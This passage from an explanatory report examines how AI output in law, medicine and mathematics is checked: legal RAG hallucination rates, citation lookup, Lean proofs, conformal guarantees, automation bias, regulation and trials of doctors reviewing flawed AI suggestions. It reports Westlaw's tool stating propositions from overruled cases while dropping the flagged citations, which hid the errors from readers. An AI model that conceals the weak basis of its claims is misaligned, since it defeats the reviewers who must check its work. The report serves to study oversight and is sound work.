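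More recent systems have the same problems. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of four language models with either BM25, a search method that matches words, or E5, which matches meanings. The 317 questions covered the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Luxembourg's Civil Code. Depending on the system, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. They then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. The table gives the share of faulty answers for the four systems that used GPT-4 or GPT-5.

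| System | GDPR, first set | Civil Code, first set | GDPR, expert's set | Civil Code, expert's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 31% | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 20% | 8% | 23% | 34% |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 20% | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 36% | 22% | 18% | 25% |

On the first set, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 with one search method and worse with the other, so neither a newer model nor a particular search method was enough by itself. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carried over to the expert's questions. But the rate for GPT-5 with BM25, the system with the lowest rate on the Civil Code, rose from 8% to 34%. It rose from 10% to 31% on ordinary research questions about the code, and from none out of five to 32% on questions with a false premise. Many of the systems accepted false premises and built on them, for example when asked how the GDPR requires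 companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not.

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. In the first set, 1.5% of the claims that GPT-5 with BM25 made about the GDPR were faulty, but its answers averaged 18 claims, so a fifth of the answers contained at least one faulty claim. The faulty claims include unsupported ones, which may still be true. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims, but for several systems it is higher than the broader rate. Their definitions should make that impossible, so the stricter figures are hard to use.

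Medical systems with retrieval also keep making errors, as the prescription study and Jung and colleagues' repeated clinical query showed.

### Looking up citations and quotations

A citation check looks up the case name and reference from an answer in a database of court decisions. It has to check that both belong to the same decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The reference is real, but it leads to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A quotation check compares the quoted words with the text of the decision and flags any difference, even a harmless one such as "exclusions" for "carve-outs".

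Ordinary programs can make these comparisons, and a match they find is as reliable as the database. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because a real case may be missing from the database.

Looking up every citation before displaying it could remove a common kind of error. Liu and colleagues gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations that resulted. The share with no matching case was around 25% for GPT-3.5 models and 1.2% for GPT-4o models from mid-2024, but 6.6% for the later GPT-5.1. Since the researchers found all these errors by lookup, the same check before display could have stopped them. It could also have stopped most of the invented cases that have reached courts.

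Lookup can't establish that a case supports the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that this depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source, among other things. In the 2024 test, Westlaw's tool produced a false claim that passes both checks, because the case exists and the quoted words appear in the opinion. According to its answer, the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* recognised participants' "full intellectual property protection" for what they created in the game Second Life. The court was in fact describing an announcement by the defendant.

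A check that removes bad citations can make errors harder to find. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat propositions from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspected that the tool wrote the statement first and then suppressed any citation that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. Without the citation, the reader lacked the easiest way to discover that the claim was false.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source, and developers can give that job to another model. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 had an error. A GPT-5 system that could search legal databases found 84% of the errors, including 83% of the misrepresented holdings but only 53% of the wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55%, which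 implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the test citations were wrong, and the proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in a document with a lower error rate. A checker like this can save a lawyer a lot of work, but like a human reviewer, it misses some errors and can't guarantee that any particular citation is correct.

### Checking proofs by computer

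In mathematics, a program can check the reasoning itself. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and the Lean software checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, even if its author is unreliable.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

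None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to the Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Nobody had given those proofs to the checker, so it did not miss the error. The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable, because a single mistake caused all three and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean rejects any proof containing an invalid step, and a sign error usually produces one.

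Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the English one. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

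A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose a typo made the theorem apply only to *n* both greater than 3 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof. A careless reader might then believe that Lean had checked Fermat's Last Theorem.

Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release and estimates that for 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that people had still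 not checked this systematically, but saw no reason to expect the papers to fail.

Comparing a mathematical statement with its formal version is often easy for an expert, but it can be a large job. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The checker can also have bugs, and Lean has had at least one that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject every invalid proof.

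Computer-checked proof offers the strongest guarantee of any check here because it covers every step of an argument. It can also cover calculations in a financial report. But most claims in medicine and law have no agreed formal version, so a proof checker such as Lean can't check them. For example, nobody has formally defined what it means for a case to support an argument.

### Statistical guarantees

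Conformal methods give a numerical guarantee without requiring a formal version of the claim. They use a calibration set, which contains questions like those the system will face, the model's answers, a confidence score for each answer, and a label showing whether it is correct.

Conformal abstention uses this set to choose how confident the model must be before the system shows its answer. Suppose a hospital wants the system to give a wrong answer to at most 5% of questions, and it has 99 calibration questions. The model got 79 right and 20 wrong. If *n* is the number of calibration questions, *k* the number of wrong answers above the threshold and *α* the permitted error rate, the hospital picks the lowest threshold for which

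(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With *n* = 99 and *α* = 0.05, *k* can be at most 4. Suppose the model's five most confident wrong answers had scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86. The threshold is then 0.86, and the system answers only when its confidence is higher. If 60 of the right answers also scored above 0.86, the system would have answered 64 of the 99 questions, four of them wrongly.

The guarantee assumes that the next user's question comes from the same source as the 99, so that any of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one. The system gives the new question a wrong answer only if that answer is among the five most confident wrong answers to the 100 questions. At most five questions can meet that condition, so the chance that the system answers the new one wrongly is at most 5%.

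This works even if the confidence scores are unrelated to correctness, but the system then has to abstain much more often. A threshold that let through 4 of the 20 wrong answers would let through only about 16 of the 79 right ones. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so the error rate among the answers it gives can be higher. In the example, 4 of the 64 answers given are wrong, or about 6%.

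The method also cannot guarantee zero wrong answers. Even if no wrong answer in the calibration set is above the threshold, the formula gives an upper bound of 1/(*n* + 1) on the error rate, which is 1% for 99 questions. To guarantee a rate of at most one wrong answer per 100,000 questions, a developer would need at least 99,999 marked calibration questions, unless the system abstained on everything.

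Conformal factuality applies the same idea to long answers by deleting doubtful claims. A developer splits each calibration answer into claims, scores them and finds the highest score of any false claim. Suppose the highest scores for nine answers are 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.41, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.93, where 0 means the answer had no false claims. To get an 80% guarantee, the developer multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8, which gives 8, and takes the eighth-lowest score, 0.71. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores 0.71 or less.

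If a new answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.30, the user sees only the first three, which score above the filter's cutoff of 0.71. There is at least an 80% chance that all the claims left in a new answer are true, because the filter fails only if the answer has a false claim scoring above 0.71, which would put it among the worst two of the ten answers. The guarantee does not cover what the filter deletes. If the claim that scored 0.66 was a true warning about a drug interaction, removing it could harm a patient even if all the remaining claims are true.

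### What the average hides

Conformal guarantees apply to the average over cases like those in the calibration set, not to each individual case. Suppose 90% of a hospital's questions concern common drugs, and the system answers 1% of them wrongly. The other 10% concern rare drugs, and it answers 41% of those wrongly. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so the system meets a 5% target. A doctor who relied on that figure when asking about a rare drug would greatly underestimate the risk of a wrong answer. The hospital could calibrate separately for rare drugs, but it would need enough marked questions about them, and the new guarantee would still apply only to the average over rare drugs.

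The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold that is too low. With 99 questions, a 5% target and a model that is often wrong, the true error rate has about a one in ten chance of exceeding 8%. A larger calibration set makes this less likely.

New questions may also differ from the calibration set, and then the guarantee no longer holds. In Das and colleagues' first set, GPT-5 with BM25 gave 14 faulty answers to 168 questions about the Civil Code. With a target of at most 9% faulty answers, conformal abstention would have let that system answer every question, since (14 + 1)/(168 + 1) is 8.9%. But on the legal expert's questions about the same code, 34% of its answers were faulty. Users' questions also change in practice, for example when a new drug reaches the market or a court overturns a precedent.

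As with an observed zero, the guarantee also weakens if the graders overlook errors, in this case when they mark the calibration set.

Many systems use a confidence threshold that hasn't been calibrated, so it guarantees nothing. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a system that averages three signals: whether repeated answers agree, whether rewording the question produces a similar answer, and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average is below a fixed cutoff of 0.45. GPT-4o should have abstained on ten questions that each came with two contradictory sources, but it answered seven. It had picked one of the sources and stuck to it, so its answers were consistent and used words from the text.

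Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient fixed this, and GPT-4o then made no errors on the 50 test questions, with or without the threshold. It declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. By the rule of three, 50 questions without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%.

The table sets out what each check guarantees and what can still go wrong.

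| Check | Guarantee | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The model received the retrieved passages | The passages are wrong or outdated, or the model misreads or ignores them |
| Citation lookup | The database contains a case with that name and reference | The case does not support the claim |
| Quotation matching | The quoted words appear in the source | The words are out of context, or report someone else's position |
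| A second model checking support | None, only a measured detection rate | Missed errors and false alarms |
| Formal proof checking | The formal statement follows from the axioms, if the checker has no relevant bug | The formal statement differs from the English one |
| Conformal abstention | On average, at most a chosen share of questions receive a wrong answer, if new questions resemble the calibration set | The answer at hand is wrong, errors concentrate in one group of cases, or the questions change |
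| Conformal factuality | On average, at least a chosen share of filtered answers contain no false claim, under the same condition | The same failures, and the loss of true claims that mattered |

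## The case for and against relying on a human reviewer

A database lookup can show that a court decision exists, but somebody still has to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument. In medicine, law and finance, a professional usually does this kind of checking.

Defenders of human review argue first that a reviewer can bring in evidence the model never had. A doctor who has examined a patient may know that the medication list in the file is out of date, while a model working from the file can only repeat it. Similarly, a lawyer can telephone the client. A second model reading the same documents cannot add evidence in this way.

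Professionals also have duties and can be punished for breaching them. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, points out in *Misuse of AI* (2026) that AI "has no separate legal personality". A solicitor can be fined, struck off or held in contempt of court, while a chatbot cannot. The solicitor therefore has a strong reason to check, and a client who suffers harm has somebody to pursue.

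Defenders can add that even a reviewer who catches only 30% of a model's errors is useful if they add none of their own.

### What the rules require

In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, because the states license and discipline American lawyers. Under the opinion, a lawyer may breach the duty of competence by relying on a model's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read all the others. This is sensible, but by the rule of three, 60 accurate summaries would still be compatible with an error rate of 5%.

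The SRA updated its guidance on supervision, *Effective supervision*, on 12 June 2026. Under its two paragraphs on AI, firms must give AI-assisted work "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for it. The guidance creates no new standards, and its advice about supervising people is much more concrete than its advice about AI. A supervisor might need some awareness of every high-risk file, but a small sample may be enough for standardised, low-risk work if it includes work that the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at.

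One of the SRA's fictional case studies, which doesn't involve AI, shows how little a nominal reviewer may add. A partner oversees six paralegals who advise clients on leases from a template. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template, and the partner doesn't meaningfully check the advice before it goes out. The mistake lasts more than five years and leads to a £15,000 fine for the firm.

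In August the SRA followed the guidance with a warning notice. Solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and relying on AI is no defence if a citation is false. A supervisor who fails to review a junior's work adequately may be in breach too. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026), the regulator received 42 reports of potential misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. Nobody knows how many documents solicitors drafted with AI in that time, so the reports can't be used to calculate an error rate.

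The European Union's AI Act instead puts duties on the companies that supply AI systems. Its Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices, credit scoring and tools that help judges research the law. A law firm's drafting assistant would not normally count. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

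These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that Article 14 places the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias on the provider, who controls only some of its causes. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the hospital or bank that uses the system has far more influence over tiredness, workload, training and time pressure, which also contribute to the bias. They think there is a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Enforcement would also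 be hard, because one wrong decision does not prove that the reviewer was biased, and for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that software that supports clinical decisions avoids regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, its maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The agency recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, what data they used, and what information is missing for the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the test because a clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. This limit is sensible, but the test does not consider whether clinicians actually carry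 out the review.

Financial regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, requires firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system, whatever technology they use. The *GenAI* section of FINRA's 2026 report lists human review of model outputs among the measures that firms "may want to consider". Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in October, which LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes as help in applying the existing framework.

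The lawyers' rules, Article 14, and the FDA's and FINRA's guidance set no minimum detection rate for reviewers, so a firm can comply without knowing what share of the model's errors its reviewers notice.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which the FDA calls errors of commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing the wrong dose because the software recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking an allergy because the software did not mention it. Errors of omission are especially hard to avoid when reviewing a summary, because a reviewer can check every sentence against the patient's file and still not notice what the model left out.

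Researchers have observed automation bias with language models as well as older software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning when they used a leading model that was sometimes wrong.

Fluent text makes the problem worse because it gives the reader few clues about where the errors are. A tired junior's bad memo often has clumsy sentences or gaps near the weak points, whereas a model writes an invented precedent in the same assured style as a real one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely language models' answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though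 the answers were no more accurate.

Without clues about which claims are wrong, a reviewer has to check them all. Suppose a memo makes 40 claims and it takes four minutes to find and read the source for each. A full check takes two hours and 40 minutes, which may be more time than the model saved. A reviewer with only 40 minutes can check ten claims. If every claim is equally likely to be wrong, the reviewer will catch about 25% of the errors, however carefully they read the ten sources.

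If 1% of a model's claims are false, a reviewer who checks 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. After several clean memos, many people would start to check less. The classic evidence for this is a 1993 flight-simulator study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which volunteers did several tasks at once while an automated system watched the engines. Volunteers whose system had been consistently reliable or unreliable noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system kept switching between the two. The problem largely disappeared when watching the engines was the only task. A professional who reviews AI drafts between phone calls is in the riskier position of doing several tasks at once, although checking a legal memo is very different from watching a simulator gauge.

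Even reviewers who keep looking tend to miss rare things. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who rarely find anything give up sooner and become less willing to say they have seen something. The effect also occurs in experts, including radiologists who read mammograms.

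These experiments used pictures, so applying their results to text is an inference. It seems a fair one for a reviewer who skims a draft and waits for something to look wrong. It applies much less to one who opens the source for each citation and compares the two, because the rarity of mismatches doesn't change whether a given quotation matches its source. Rarity would instead matter earlier, by making the reviewer less likely to open the source at all.

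Skills may also fade. Van Zyl cites a study in which endoscopists' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28% to 22% after they got used to working with it. If the same happens to lawyers who stop doing their own research, their detection rate could fall even if they remain just as careful.

### How many errors are left

The formula behind the earlier example of a pharmacist checking prescriptions is

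residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*),

where *e* is the model's error rate (here, the share of claims that are false) and *d* is the detection rate. It assumes that the reviewer corrects every error noticed and adds no new ones.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a document has 40 claims, each claim has a 1% chance of being false, and the reviewer catches 70% of the false ones. After review, the chance that a given claim is false is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. If errors occur independently, the chance that the document still contains at least one is 1 − 0.997⁴⁰, or about 11%. Without review it would be 33%. Review is clearly worth having, but to lower the chance of an error to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 97.5% of the false claims.

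In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult documents, so fewer documents would contain an error than the formula predicts. Those that did would contain more errors, though.

A better model helps less than it should if reviewers become less careful. The table shows results for the same 40-claim document under different combinations of model quality and reviewer care.

| False claims before review | Detection rate | Errors left per 10,000 claims | Documents with an error left |
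|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 18% |
| 5% | 70% | 150 | 45% |
| 1% | 70% | 30 | 11% |
| 1% | 30% | 70 | 24% |

Suppose a firm starts in the second row, with 5% of claims false and reviewers who catch 70% of them, then buys a model that makes a fifth as many errors. The errors left per 10,000 claims fall from 150 to 30 if its reviewers stay as alert as before, but only to 70 if their detection rate drops to 30%.

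A firm that starts in the first row, with very alert reviewers, could end up worse off. If the new model makes them less alert, so that they catch 30% of errors instead of 90%, the errors left rise from 50 to 70. This happens whenever the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the model's error rate shrinks. Here the missed share grows sevenfold, from 10% to 70%, while the error rate shrinks fivefold.

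The luggage experiment suggests that rarity alone is unlikely to have so large an effect. In 1,000 images, the volunteers would miss 35 of 500 tools when tools were common and 3 of 10 when they were rare. Tools became 50 times rarer and misses about 12 times rarer, so the prevalence effect removed much of the benefit but not all. Trust and time pressure could remove more, and because no formula predicts how much, a firm has to measure its reviewers' detection rate again whenever it changes models.

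Reviewers can also change true claims to false ones. If they do this to a share *f* of the true claims, the formula becomes

residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If 1% of a model's claims are false and a reviewer corrects 70% of those, review does more harm than good once the reviewer also spoils more than about 0.7% of the true claims, or seven in every thousand. If 5% of the claims are false, that threshold rises to about 37 in every thousand. So the more accurate the model, the fewer true claims a reviewer can spoil before review does more harm than good. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a related concern that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by naming automation bias and no other bias, gives providers a reason to design systems that encourage people to overrule them too often.

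### When people and AI do worse together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most thorough evidence on whether people improve a machine's decisions. It combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

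People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (an effect size of 0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. People working with AI did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, though only about a tenth of the results came from these tasks.

The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. In one experiment, people classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and the AI was 73% accurate, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.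 The likely explanation is that people need to know the subject to overrule the AI at the right times.

These results weaken the idea that any qualified person makes an AI system safer, but they are less damaging to the kind of review that professional rules describe. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them tested older kinds of AI, and many asked people to answer on the spot. A lawyer can settle a question by opening the court's judgment, while people guessing about hotel reviews had no such source to check. The comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone also matters more to someone deciding whether to automate a task than to a lawyer, who must read a document before filing it regardless of the average results.

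The result suggests that problems are more likely when reviewers check work on subjects where the model outperforms them, which will happen more often as models improve. The SRA considers the human version of this problem in another case study, in which a solicitor three years into practice has to supervise a colleague with 20 years' experience but no authorisation to litigate. The SRA thinks the arrangement can work with clear roles and suitable systems. The solicitor remains responsible, but that doesn't guarantee that they would notice the colleague's mistakes.

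### Legitimacy and blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can cause harm even when the reviewer causes no harm. He examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks they all assume that people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, but the research he reviews suggests that people mostly cannot.

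Green's second objection is that such policies make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency that might have had to show that an algorithm was accurate enough to use can instead promise that an official will check its output. The vendor can then say that its product only advises, while the agency says that a person decided. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then have a chance to object.

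Green wrote about government tools such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but his argument applies fairly well here too. Under the FDA's test for decision-support software, for example, the possibility of human review leads to lighter regulation. But the FDA excludes urgent decisions from this treatment and expects makers to explain how their software works. Green's demand for evidence also seems hard to reject. If a hospital cites review as the reason its AI-written notes are safe, it ought to know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

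Green's argument is weaker if it means that review is worthless until someone proves it works. Many lawyers and doctors will use language models whether or not anyone has justified their use, and a solicitor who opens every cited case is already removing false citations. But Green does show that a promise of review should not count as evidence of accuracy.

Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with the reviewers themselves. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to a car's crumple zone, which buckles in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought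 the light meant the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them.

Language models can put people in a similar position. For example, a junior doctor might have to approve 60 clinical notes by the end of a shift, all drafted by software the hospital bought. The vendor chose the model and the hospital set the workload, but the doctor's name is on the notes. If a false statement in one of them harms a patient, the doctor is the easiest person to blame. Laux and Ruschemeier's point about Article 14 is relevant here, because the people with the most influence over automation bias may not be the ones the law holds accountable for it.

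Elish's argument is much weaker for a solicitor who chooses to use a public chatbot, has a week to prepare a filing and does not look up the cases. That solicitor has nearly all the control, since a few minutes with a legal database would expose the invented cases. Professional rules treat this solicitor much like a reviewer who had little control, because both approved the text and must answer for it. Under a fairer rule, responsibility would also depend on how much time and information each reviewer had, and who decided that.

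## What doctors catch and miss

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to give them computer output containing known mistakes and count how many they miss. Medicine has the best experiments of this kind, with doctors as the reviewers. Most use invented patients because it would be unethical to plant errors in the care of real ones.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

A standard reference point is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The AI system was simulated and did not involve a language model. It suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and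 the wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, all three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When it was wrong, experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right. That group had only five members, according to a press release from the publisher, RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

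These figures may not match practice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the 12 with wrong suggestions if they had seen only the images. If those images were harder than the rest, some of the drop would have happened anyway. Real tools also tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of image, whereas here the researchers chose which images got wrong suggestions. Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 is a high rate, and it could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a reliable tool. In that case, the experiment understates the problem. But the errors may also have been cruder, or the initial run of correct suggestions more persuasive, than those radiologists meet at work.

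An AI tool in actual use can improve results overall even if doctors sometimes follow its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. This result is compatible with that of Dratsch and colleagues, who measured what happens when a system is wrong, because the Swedish trial measured the net effect of a working system.

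Wrong suggestions may also change where doctors look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so some may not have looked closely enough to weigh the evidence against the AI's suggestion.

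### Following a language model's wrong diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the other half received deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

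Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The participating doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

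These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If the doctors did as well on those three cases as the first group did overall, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

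The trial shows that a short course does not make doctors immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor took it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice.

A trial in Madrid provides that missing comparison. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors each hold 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. A second AI system listened and suggested diagnoses in every consultation, and a computer decided at random whether the doctor could see them. The cases were difficult enough for the system to make errors of its own, so nobody planted any.

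When the doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Much of the agreement would therefore have occurred without any influence from the AI, because the same symptoms can mislead both a doctor and a model.

After adjustment, the difference between the two conditions was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +37, so the result is compatible with anything from no overreliance to a great deal of it. Another count from the same trial suggests overreliance. When doctors could see the suggestions, their first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations, and in 73 of those it matched a correct suggestion. That leaves six consultations, out of the 51 with a wrong suggestion, in which the doctor apparently still reached the right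 diagnosis. When the suggestions were hidden, the corresponding figure was 14 out of 47. This comparison is rough because it ignores differences between doctors and between cases.

The system still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the right one was among them in about 75% of consultations when they could see the system's suggestions and 62% when they could not. The benefit came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, doctors did about eight points worse with the system, but Cusacovich and colleagues judged difficulty by how well doctors had done without it, which makes a drop on "easy" cases more likely by chance. The comparison favours the system because doctors working without it could not look anything up. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

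### Sending messages that contain errors

What professional rules mean by review is closer to checking a finished text than to deciding on a diagnosis. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of checking with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor received 18 messages from fictitious patients with AI-drafted replies, and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

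Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

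At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors. Since 22% of the drafts were faulty, about 15% of the messages would still have been faulty after review.

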